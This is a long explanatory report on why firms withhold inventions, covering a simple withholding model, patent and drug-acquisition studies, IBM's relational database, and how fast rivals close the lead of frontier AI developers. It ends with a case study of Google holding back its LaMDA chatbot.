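Under these assumptions, withholding looks very unlikely to pay in a fast-moving field. If h is 3, the expected loss is 3 times 500, so M would have to exceed R by more than 1,500. With R at 80, the firm would have to earn more than 1,580 a year while withholding, nearly 20 times what it would earn by selling. That would take an extremely profitable old business or a very valuable internal use for the invention.

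A higher interest rate favors withholding because later losses count for less. At an interest rate of 20 percent, the highest arrival rate at which the firm should withhold doubles from 4 to 8 percent a year. Managers who care mainly about the next few years' profits may behave as if the interest rate were high, and so hold back products that their shareholders would want them to sell.

The result depends heavily on whether being first brings a lasting advantage. Suppose the firm's income would fall to 30 as soon as a rival arrived, even if the firm had released the invention first. It would then lose nothing by waiting, and it should withhold the invention whenever M exceeds R, however soon the rival is likely to arrive. Kodak was closer to this situation than people often assume, because it led the American market for digital cameras and still struggled to make money from them.

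The model also leaves out copying. If rivals learn from a released product, R will shrink over time, which makes withholding more attractive. And managers have to guess all of these numbers. Xerox's managers saw no separate business in Ethernet, so they would have set R far too low.

### Two exceptions

Withholding an invention can pay even when rivals are close, for two reasons. The table shows how the answer changes with M held at 100 and the interest rate at 10 percent.

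| Situation | R | F | Withholding pays if a rival takes, on average, longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 80 | 30 | 25 years |
| The firm can shut rivals out of most of the market | 80 | 75 | 2.5 years |
| Release costs the firm 30 a year | 50 | 30 | 4 years |
| Release costs the firm 60 a year | 20 | 30 | No minimum: it always pays |

One exception is a firm that can bar rivals. It may hold a strong patent or, like AT&T with its telephone lines, control something that the rival's product needs. A rival with a working product may then be unable to sell much of it, so F stays close to R. If F equals R, the firm loses nothing when a rival appears, and it should withhold the invention as long as M is larger than R. AT&T could block rival answering machines this way, but not rival tape recorders.

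The other exception is a product that is costly to release. The firm might have to compensate people it injures, or lose customers for its other products. If these costs reduce R by 60 a year, the firm would earn only 20 a year by releasing first, less than the 30 it would earn if a rival did so. Withholding is then more profitable no matter how soon a rival might release the product. Liggett & Myers may have been in this position with its safer cigarette, if selling it would have implied that the company's other cigarettes were unsafe.

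This exception depends on whose income the harm reduces. If customers blame the whole industry for a rival's dangerous product, F falls as well as R, so a firm that stays out of the market no longer keeps its full 30 a year, and withholding protects it less. Harm to people who can't sue or take their business elsewhere doesn't reduce R. A firm that cared only about profit would ignore that harm, so managers who hold a product back for the sake of such people are giving up income.

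### How often do firms leave patents unused on purpose?

The largest survey on this question covers inventors in 20 European countries, Israel, the United States and Japan. For *Used, blocking and sleeping patents*, Torrisi, Gambardella and colleagues (2016) sampled applications to the European Patent Office, most of them first filed between 2003 and 2005. Between 2009 and 2011 they wrote to one randomly chosen inventor per application, and about 20 percent replied. After removing incomplete answers and failed or withdrawn applications, they had about 8,100 patents and pending applications from private companies.

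Owners used 60.6 percent of these patents commercially, by putting the invention into a product or process, licensing it, selling the patent or starting a company with it. The researchers call another 26.3 percent strategic non-use, because the owner did not use the patent and the inventor rated blocking competitors as an important or very important reason for filing it. The remaining 13.1 percent were "sleeping" patents, which the owner did not use and for which the inventor did not rate blocking competitors as an important reason for filing.

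Strategic non-use was most common where the theory would lead one to expect it:

- Large companies left 30 percent of their patents unused in this way, almost twice the share among small and medium-sized ones.
- The share was 33 percent in chemicals and pharmaceuticals, where a few patents can protect a whole product, and 27 percent in electrical and mechanical engineering.
- It was 36 percent in Japan, compared with 24 percent in both the United States and the group of European countries and Israel.

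The researchers also found that strategic non-use was more common when several other parties had competed for the same patent. This fits Gilbert and Newbery's argument that the threat of a rival makes an unused patent worth having. It is also consistent with the simple model, because a patent that blocks a competitor lowers the cost of waiting.

However, inventors in the survey rated blocking rivals as an important reason for about 67 percent of all the patents, and the shares above imply that the figure was about two-thirds for used and unused patents alike. The survey therefore doesn't show that 26.3 percent of inventions were off the market because their owners wanted to block rivals. Many unused blocking patents probably protect a product that the company does sell, by covering similar versions that a competitor might otherwise make. Such patents may reduce competition, but they don't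 necessarily keep a better product off the market.

Inventors may also not know what their employers did with their inventions. Missing answers and "don't know" responses about use removed about 40 percent of the company patents from the sample, and "don't know" was more common in large firms, which matter most here. A statistical test gave no sign that the missing answers distorted the results, and counting the unclear answers differently gave very similar results. But the survey recorded only whether firms had used their patents within about four to eight years, and some may have used them later. It also had no question about whether a firm had left an invention unused to protect its own older product.

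In the American survey by Walsh and colleagues, firms left 17 percent of patents unused at least partly to keep rivals out, and 3 percent purely for that reason. More patents had failed commercially than were left unused to block others. The true rate of deliberate shelving is probably much closer to 3 percent than to 26 percent, although neither survey measured it directly.

### Drug projects that ended after a takeover

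A firm can also shelve an invention by buying the company developing it or the rights to it. The drug maker Questcor had a US monopoly on a type of hormone treatment through Acthar, which doctors use for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 it bought the US rights to develop Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and then did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, accused Questcor of having "thwarted a nascent challenge" to its monopoly.

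In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Cunningham, Ederer and Ma tried to find out how often this happens. They tracked more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies over about 25 years, including after projects changed hands. They called an acquisition overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same kind of condition in the same way, such as lowering blood pressure by blocking calcium channels.

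After a takeover, drug projects bought by a company with a similar drug were 23.4 percent less likely to show signs of continued development in a given year than projects bought by a company without one. The difference did not exist before the takeovers. It came mainly from projects that stopped immediately and never restarted, rather than from slower work.

The effect was strongest for drugs with few existing competitors and for buyers whose own patents still had a long time to run. These buyers had the most to protect, which in the simple model means a large gap between M and R. Overlapping deals also clustered just below the price at which companies had to notify the government before a merger, while other deals did not. Projects in the overlapping deals just below that price were especially likely to end.

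Cunningham and colleagues estimated the number of "killer acquisitions", deals whose purpose was to end a competing project, in three steps:

1. In a given year, 17.5 percent of projects bought by non-overlapping companies showed continued development, after statistical adjustments, compared with 13.4 percent of those bought by overlapping companies.
2. They assumed that each overlapping deal was either a killer acquisition, with no chance of further development, or an ordinary one, with the usual 17.5 percent. To bring the average down to 13.4 percent, 23.4 percent of the overlapping deals had to be killer acquisitions.
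3. Overlapping deals made up 22.7 percent of all acquisitions, so killer acquisitions made up about 5.3 percent of the total, or around 46 a year.

The estimate rises to 7.4 percent, or 63 a year, if the benchmark is instead projects that nobody bought. A different method, based on the share of projects that never advanced after a takeover, gives at least 29 a year. The researchers call their main figures conservative, because some buyers may continue a rival project for a while before ending it.

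They also tested several innocent explanations. Buyers might acquire a firm with many projects and keep only the best, but the result held for firms with a single project. Buyers might want the technology, but their later drugs were no more similar to the ones they had bought. They might want the scientists, but only 22 percent of the inventors moved to the buyer, and those who did filed fewer patents than before. Overlapping buyers might have been buying failing projects cheaply, but they did not pay significantly less than other buyers.

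These findings don't show what any particular buyer intended. Companies choose what to buy, so overlapping projects may differ from others in ways that the records don't show. A buyer with a similar drug may also be better at spotting a project that would have failed. The study counts abandoned projects, and most drug projects never reach patients anyway. It estimates that about 13 more projects a year would continue if overlapping projects survived at the same rate as those that nobody bought. The effect on the public is also hard to judge, because the hope of a profitable sale may encourage people to start drug companies.

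Buying a competitor to shelve its invention works unusually well in the drug industry, because a patent ties the technology to a particular drug and stops others from copying it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that large technology companies may do something similar when they buy small ones, but note that patents protect those inventions less strongly and that skilled employees matter more. Most of the drug inventors in their study went to work elsewhere after the takeover. Where patents are weak, inventors who leave can take much of what they know to another company, so buying one rival does little to delay the next.

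## How do rivals catch up with an invention that is not for sale?

Rivals usually catch up without handling the product, by working on the same problem themselves, reading the leader's papers, hiring its staff, buying the same parts and hearing about what it has built. Keeping an invention off the market fully blocks only one route, which is buying the product and copying it. In the simple model of withholding, these routes together determine h, the yearly rate at which rivals arrive. In a 1980s survey of American firms, the details of a new product generally reached rivals within about a year. In 2026, the best AI models that anyone could download trailed the best closed ones by roughly four to eight months.

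### The routes

Rivals can develop the invention independently, with no information from the leader. German engineers were working on magnetic tape at about the time AT&T ordered Bell Labs to stop. Z.ai, a Beijing company whose AI models come close to the best American ones, may be a current example. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives Z.ai's skill as the simplest explanation for its results, and notes that the company has worked on one line of models longer than almost anyone. The first model in that line appeared in March 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT.

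Knowing that something can be done also helps rivals. Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, calls this the "four minute mile" effect, because other runners soon matched that record once the first man had set it. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Several other developers followed within months, sometimes using several times less computing power.

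Rivals can learn from published research both that an invention works and how it works. A small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how quickly ideas spread between firms. The most common lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology, so publishing its science probably shortens a firm's lead.

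Employees who leave take knowledge that never appears in a paper, such as which experiments failed. Researchers who left Xerox took their knowledge of Ethernet and page description with them. In AI, people have moved from OpenAI to the smaller French company Mistral AI, but people also move in the other direction, and the richest companies can pay more. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at the Chinese company DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

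When firms share suppliers, a newcomer can buy what it can't make, which is how so many firms could enter the digital camera market. Competing AI developers also buy or rent similar chips, but they need enormous numbers of them. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. American export controls also restrict what Chinese companies can buy, although some rent chips through cloud services or smuggle them.

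A demonstration shows rivals what to build, though they still have to work out how. Canon beat Sony to market with an electronic camera after Sony had demonstrated one, and Apple designed a much cheaper mouse after seeing PARC's.

A rival can often catch up fastest by copying a product that is on sale, because it can take the product apart and test its own version against it. The equivalent for AI models is distillation.

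### IBM and the relational database

IBM lost the lead in relational databases mainly through its own published papers. In the 1960s it had developed a database program, the Information Management System (IMS), which stored data in a hierarchy, like folders inside folders. Programmers had to spell out the path to each piece of data. If a bank filed its accounts by branch and wanted a list of every overdrawn customer, someone had to write a program to search each branch in turn. In 1970 Edgar Codd, a researcher at IBM, proposed the relational database, which would keep data in plain tables. Users would state what they wanted, and the software would work out how to find it.

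In 1973 IBM started a project called System R to test whether Codd's idea would work on an industrial scale, according to IBM's *The relational database*. Donald Chamberlin and Raymond Boyce designed SQL, the language in which users write their requests. Patricia Selinger developed an optimizer, which compares several ways of answering a request and chooses the most efficient. Raymond Lorie invented a compiler that saved the chosen plan for reuse.

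IBM let the team publish. Its first paper on SQL appeared in 1974, while the company was still selling IMS. The Register's *Codd almighty! How IBM cracked System R* (2013) describes how the relational model intrigued academic computer scientists, and a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built its own relational system, Ingres. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) attributes the later success of American database companies to industrial research, government-funded academic work and commercial competition.

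In 1979, Larry Ellison's small company Relational Software, later renamed Oracle, began selling a relational database that used SQL. IBM acknowledges that this was the first on the market. According to techshoulders' *System R*, Ellison's company worked from IBM's published papers. That page is unsigned and is weak evidence alone, but the dates support it. IBM did not sell a relational database until it introduced SQL/DS in 1981, so Ellison had no IBM product to copy.

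Some of IBM's people also left for Esvel, Tandem and Oracle, according to *The 1995 SQL Reunion* (McJones, 1997), the edited transcript of a meeting of System R veterans.

IBM was slow to sell relational databases partly because of its existing business. At the Computer History Museum's *RDBMS Workshop* (2007), former IBM employees said that IMS, the company's older database, dominated its thinking and that its relational products received few resources. They recalled a particular concern that these products might weaken the position of MVS, the operating system of IBM's large mainframes. None of IBM's operating divisions accepted Query by Example, another relational tool from its researchers, as a product. According to the museum's summary of another session, which included people from Ingres and Oracle, the delay let those two companies enter the market before IBM.

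The other reason was speed. Testers of System R found it slow, though its databases were much easier to design and change. In 1981 System R's own team wrote that users had to weigh a "performance degradation" against these advantages. According to InformationWeek's *IBM DB2's 25th Anniversary* (2008), people mocked the first relational databases because they ran so slowly compared with older systems.

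It is hard to tell which reason mattered more. Both obstacles were shrinking around 1980, just before IBM began to sell, because a rival was already selling and computers were getting faster. The workshop's evidence also comes from people recalling events more than 20 years later, and many of them had worked on the relational side and had reason to resent IMS. But the shortage of resources they described suggests that IBM did too little to commercialize the invention, because more money might have sped it up sooner.

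IBM launched DB2, its relational database for large mainframes, on 7 June 1983, four years after Oracle's product. The delay gave Oracle, then a tiny company, time to become a lasting competitor, but it did not keep IBM out of the market. In 1999 the National Research Council listed both among the companies that dominated a worldwide database industry with about $8 billion in annual revenue.

### How quickly secrets leak

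Oracle had the advantage of IBM's papers. For a 1985 article, the economist Edwin Mansfield obtained data from 100 American firms on how fast information reaches rivals in general. On average, rivals knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail what a new product or process was and how it worked within about a year.

A firm may therefore lose its secret before it has a product. Rivals typically hear of a three-year project by its halfway point at the latest, and they keep what they have learned whether the firm sells the product or shelves it.

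Rivals who know about an invention still have to work out how to make it. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) estimated that, across 48 new products, imitation cost on average about 65 percent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 percent as long. Rivals imitated about 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years.

Combining the two surveys gives a rough idea of the lag. Suppose a leader spends four years on an invention and a rival hears of it after 18 months. If the rival starts at once and needs 70 percent of the leader's time, or 2.8 years, it finishes 4.3 years after the leader began, about four months behind.

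Actual lags are usually longer, because most rivals wait to see whether a product sells before they copy it. The products Mansfield and colleagues studied were on the market, so imitators could buy and examine them. Imitating a product that nobody can buy should take more time and money, so 70 percent is probably too low for a withheld invention.

A firm that withholds an invention also gives up one kind of protection, because it gains little of the experience that comes from making the product in quantity for customers. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) point to studies of aircraft and semiconductors that document the value of this experience and of a head start.

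### How long a lead lasts in AI

The top-ranked AI model changes often. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. Seventeen models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, took the lead between then and June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days.

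These changes include a company overtaking its own model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before OpenAI's o1 replaced it. o1 then led for 98 days, until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, so OpenAI was ahead for 194 days in a row. Epoch AI also counts any higher score as a new lead, even if the difference is within the margin of error. With a stricter rule, several leads would be moderately longer.

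Open-weight models are a better guide to the lag, because anyone can test them and most of the best ones come from companies with far less computing power than the leaders. Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the last date when no model of any kind was clearly better. The gap averaged four months, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

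The four-month figure is fairly generous to open-weight models. Epoch AI re-estimated the scores many times from random resamples of the data and treated an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of them. If it had to have the higher estimated score overall, the gap would be six months. The average difference in score was 8 points. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

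Government testers have looked more closely at hacking skills, which help attackers as well as defenders. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared models on 70 short tasks and several "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack step by step. One range had 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and just under seven months behind on the ranges. AISI regards the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

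The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI, compared the same model with earlier American ones on software, science and mathematics as well as hacking in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI (2026) had also tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the newest figures, with results up to October 2026.

| Tester | Open-weight model | What the test covered | Months behind |
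|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Leading models, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 |
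| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The table doesn't show a clear trend. AISI found a shrinking gap in hacking, but Epoch AI's later figure for a newer model is at the upper end of AISI's range. The two organizations use different tests, so the gap may not have widened.

Developers' own figures tend to make their models look better than they are. In August 2026 Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two months later Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking overall. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also rivaled the leading American models on key benchmarks. Only ten weeks earlier, Anthropic's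 chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put China six to 12 months behind on the most dangerous hacking skills. His estimate may still have been right, because UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the newest leading models at hacking.

Public benchmarks can mislead because developers can train their models to do well on them. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applying that correction to Epoch AI's four-month estimate would give nearly eight months, which agrees with CAISI's highest figure.

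All these figures measure how long ago the leaders' models were as good as open-weight models are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from how long open-weight models will take to match today's best. Catching up can take much longer if the leaders have just made an unusual advance. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4. AISI likewise warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

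In the simple model, lags of four to eight months correspond to arrival rates of 3 to 1.5 a year, far above the level at which withholding is worthwhile in the basic case. But these rates come from AI models that rivals could use and study, so they may be too high for a model that its developer never releases.

### What withholding takes away from rivals

Keeping a model private stops rivals from training their own models on its outputs, a practice called distillation, and probably slows them noticeably. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI suggests that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (fragments of text) from Claude. Developers can distill DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model with only about 4 billion tokens.

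Distillation works less well as the copying model gets smaller. R1 answered 71.5 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly. A model of nearly the same size trained on its outputs scored 62.1 percent, and one about 25 times smaller scored 33.8 percent. Rivals that want a strong reasoning model probably also have to train it by trial and error on a large scale, which outputs from a better model can't replace.

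Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes a rival's computing power go several times further, but not ten times. If it triples the effect, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power could do about as much as one with three-tenths, but it would lose that gain without access to the leader's model. Distillation may also explain why rivals catch up unevenly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests it as a possible reason why Kimi K3 did worse in the hardest hacking tests than elsewhere.

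Withholding a model also prevents rivals from comparing it with their own models question by question, or estimating its size from how fast it answers. But if the developer sells a smaller model distilled from the one it keeps, rivals can train on the smaller model's answers and gain some of the larger model's abilities.

When a developer withholds a model, rivals can still hire its researchers, read papers, rent chips and try the same ideas. If the developer announces what the model can do, rivals can learn from that without seeing the model. But Ho points out that even rivals who knew exactly what to do would need perhaps three months to train a new model, while the leader moved further ahead.

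The leader may also pull further ahead by using its best model for its own research. Ho thinks the effect is small so far but could widen the gap within a few years, even if rivals' computing power keeps pace.

### The lead that outsiders cannot see

Public measures may miss much of a leader's advantage because they start from a model's release. If a rival matched Mythos Preview four months after its announcement, the true lag would be at least five and a half months, because Anthropic had the model six weeks or more before announcing it.

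Public measures also leave out models that outsiders haven't been able to test widely. Epoch AI's index had no score for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organizations. CAISI did test it, on a benchmark in which models try to turn known flaws in a web browser's code into working attacks. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model, scored 21.4 percent. GPT-5.5, which customers could buy, scored 40.7 percent, and Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent. GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by almost twice as much as it trailed GPT-5.5.

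Rivals can also hold models back. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios. The lag between companies' best models, including unreleased ones, could therefore be shorter than the public figures in some cases. It is more likely to be longer, because the leading American developers have said more about models they are keeping back. Epoch AI expects its own estimate to be too low for this reason.

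## Did Google lose its lead by holding back its chatbot?

Google lost its lead in chatbots partly because it would not release its own, but the delay did little visible damage to its business. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and the company had a convincing chatbot by 2020. It kept the chatbot from the public until after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In October 2026 ChatGPT's website still had more than twice the traffic of Gemini, Google's competing chatbot. But by then Google's models were again among the strongest in the world, and its parent company, Alphabet, had far higher revenue than before ChatGPT appeared.

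### The transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) presented a new kind of neural network, a program that learns from examples. Most of the eight researchers worked at Google. The network scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation using BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. That was more than two points better than any earlier system, and the network took much less time to train.

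A transformer represents each word in a text as a list of numbers and adjusts those numbers according to the other words. In "the bank raised its rates", for example, "rates" shows that the bank is a financial one. For each word, the network calculates how much weight to give each of the others, a step called attention, and combines them accordingly. After many rounds of this, a language model predicts the next word, and it writes a whole reply one word at a time. Older networks mostly processed a text one word at a time. A transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, so developers can spread the work over many chips and train on far more text.

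Google published the method, and OpenAI used it for its own language model in 2018. Google later learned from OpenAI too. *LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on a later chatbot, cites that model and other OpenAI research. In a talk at Stanford, *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company "for sure messed up" after the transformer paper. He said it did not take the work seriously enough or buy enough computing power to build larger versions.

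### Meena and LaMDA

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's YouTube, began building a chatbot as a side project in about 2018. Google called it Meena and first described it publicly in January 2020, in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. For the paper, judges scored chatbots' replies on whether they made sense and whether they were specific to the conversation. The chatbots that made sense more often were almost always the ones people found more humanlike.

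The fullest account of what followed is a 2023 Wall Street Journal article, which Fox Business also ran as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. It relies partly on unnamed current and former employees. Meena's team wanted to release the chatbot, if only in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with its GPT-2 model. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on Meena until 2020, said Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

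Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, then joined the project, which the team renamed LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). The team had trained Meena on 40 billion words of social-media conversation. It trained LaMDA on 1.56 trillion words, about 39 times as many, according to *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022). LaMDA's developers also had its replies labeled for quality, safety and agreement with outside sources.

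In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, played two recorded conversations with LaMDA at the company's annual conference, including one in which it spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto. De Freitas and Shazeer had been trying to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, a voice helper with more than 500 million monthly users. The Assistant team experimented with it, but executives would not allow a public demonstration. Pichai asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay but did not promise to release the chatbot. They left in late 2021 and founded Character, whose software lets people chat with imitations of figures such as Socrates.

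By 2023 all eight of the transformer's authors had left Google. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, and Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI. Google's refusal to release LaMDA can't explain all the departures, because Illia Polosukhin left in 2017, before Google had a chatbot. In 2024 Google brought Shazeer and De Freitas back through a deal with Character that reportedly cost about $2.7 billion.

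### ChatGPT and Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot on a public website, on 30 November 2022. In December, Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, issued a "code red" directive to focus on the same kind of AI, according to *How AI Kingpins Lost the Chatbot War*. Fortune (2023) reported on 1 February that one of Google's AI teams had been instructed in an internal memo to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT".

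On 6 February, 68 days after ChatGPT's release, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. The next day, Microsoft, which was investing billions of dollars in OpenAI, launched a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Google's announcement included a promotional clip in which Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, but another telescope had taken one in 2004. Alphabet lost about $100 billion of its market value on 8 February, after the press noticed the error. The web book Neuron Makers presents the loss as a result of Google's panic.

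Microsoft's preview also contained factual mistakes, and some users had such disturbing conversations with the new Bing that Microsoft limited the length of chats. But investors and reporters expected Google to get its facts right, because people used it to look things up. Google opened Bard to a limited number of people in March.

### Caution or protection of search?

Google said it waited because the technology wasn't safe or accurate enough. It had published its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a military drone project. Staff also remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users got it to express support for Hitler. Two disputes at Google added to the worry. In late 2020 the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru left after a conflict over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, which Google denied.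 In 2022 Google fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who claimed that LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine says Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA that May and dropped the idea when his claims caused controversy inside the company. He is not a neutral witness, and Google said his concerns had no merit.

Employees and others familiar with the matter told the Journal that executives also feared for Google's reputation and its search advertising. Google sells ads that appear beside links, and a single written answer gives users less reason to click on either. It also sends fewer readers to the websites that supply the information.

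In its antitrust suit over Google's search monopoly, the US Department of Justice accused the company of holding back generative AI to protect that monopoly. *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) reports that government lawyers at the trial pointed to how quickly Google produced its own tools once Microsoft began competing. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, testified that the company worried about "factuality and toxicity". "We were keeping it behind the covers, but were gradually developing it," he said. Google therefore withheld LaMDA but did not shelve it.

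Google's speed in releasing Bard is weaker evidence than the government suggested, because the launch went badly enough to support the claim that the technology was not ready. Both sides were also trying to win a case. Neither the Journal's article nor Alba and Nylen's report cites a company document like the memoranda that recorded AT&T's fear of losing telephone calls.

Google released its chatbot, Bard, before it had fixed the errors. Tools built on LaMDA's technology were still recommending restaurants that did not exist. Google told the Journal that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect, because there was so much excitement. So a rival's product, rather than a technical improvement, changed Google's mind. A firm protecting its old income would be expected to act this way, but a fear of embarrassment would also have faded once the public had got used to a chatbot that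 made mistakes.

Brin said Google was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". This sounds more like fear of embarrassment than concern about harm. He has an obvious reason to prefer this explanation to the government's, but it fits the refusals from 2020 to 2022 well. Google probably feared more for its reputation than for its advertising. The two are hard to separate, though, since people use Google search, and see its ads, largely because they trust its answers.

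### What the delay cost

The clearest cost is in users. ChatGPT passed one billion monthly users on 3 June 2026, and Google announced the same milestone for its Gemini app, Bard's successor, on 11 August, according to 林 (2026), in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*. The ten-week difference understates ChatGPT's lead, because someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user. OpenAI says that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion users a week by early November. Other measures also put ChatGPT well ahead:

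| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to generative AI websites, October 2026 (Similarweb) | 55.7 percent | 24.2 percent |
| Market for AI assistant apps, end of May 2026 (Sensor Tower) | 46.4 percent | 27.7 percent |
| American adults who have ever used it, 2026 (Pew Research Center) | 44 percent | 24 percent |

The Pew figures come from NDTV Profit's *Are Users Moving Away From Google?* (2026). Gemini's share of website visits is well above the 13.6 percent it had a year earlier, but it peaked at about 27.8 percent around May 2026. Similarweb doesn't count mobile apps, so it misses much of Gemini's use on Android phones. The count of a billion Gemini users also excludes the billion people who use AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search.

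Being first seems to have given OpenAI a lasting advantage. Google builds Gemini into its search engine, its browser and Android phones, yet Gemini still gets less than half of ChatGPT's web traffic. But the advantage has limits, since Anthropic's Claude grew from 2.3 to 11.5 percent of visits in a year without being first or built into phones.

Harm from holding back the chatbot is harder to find in Alphabet's accounts. Its revenue grew from nearly $283 billion in 2022 to more than $400 billion in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it was $127.6 billion, up 25 percent from a year earlier. ChatGPT's advertising business, which began only in 2026, brings in a little over $1 billion a year, according to iProfesional's *OpenAI revela que ChatGPT maneja 20% de búsquedas de Google* (2026). Google Search makes that much in about a day and a half. OpenAI also has well over 50 million subscribers,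 and some of them would presumably have paid Google if it had offered a good chatbot first.

In the simple model of withholding, F is a firm's income after a rival has released first. Google's F was high, so it lost much less by waiting than a company that depended on chatbots for its income would have.

Google also caught up technically. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on Epoch AI's index in early 2025, a little over two years after ChatGPT's launch. Gemini 4 Carbon, launched on 28 October 2026, scored 59 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models. That put it ahead of the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Infobae's *Gemini superó los 1.000 millones de usuarios* (2026). Google at first let only selected cybersecurity specialists use Carbon, and had also restricted its predecessor, Argon.

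Brin credits the recovery to Google's neural network research, its own AI chips and its very large data centers, all of which it had built up long before ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that Google could have smashed his company if it had taken it seriously in 2023, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sergey Brin admits Google fumbled developing AI after seminal transformer paper* (2025). ChatGPT was already out by then, so Altman was faulting Google's slow response at least as much as its decision to keep LaMDA private.

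### Was it Google's "Kodak moment"?

Google's delay looks at first like the popular version of the Kodak story, and the four questions show where the resemblance ends.

| Question | Kodak's digital camera | AT&T's answering machine | Xerox's Alto | Google's LaMDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the firm see its value? | Its forecasters reportedly did | Yes, but as a threat to calls | Managers mostly did not | Its researchers did, its executives only partly |
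| Could it have sold it? | Not in 1975 | Yes | Not at a price most offices would pay | Yes, with many errors |
| Could it stop rivals? | No | Yes, on its own lines | No | No |
| How long until a rival had something similar? | 6 years, to Sony's prototype | About 19 years, to the first American sales | 10 years, to Apple's Lisa | 18 months, from the LaMDA demonstration to ChatGPT |

Google's invention was the most saleable of the four after AT&T's, but Google had the least time to sell it before a rival did. It had published the method in 2017, and OpenAI's own language models were never far behind. AT&T could keep other companies' answering machines off its lines for years, but Google had no similar power to stop a rival from putting a chatbot on a website.

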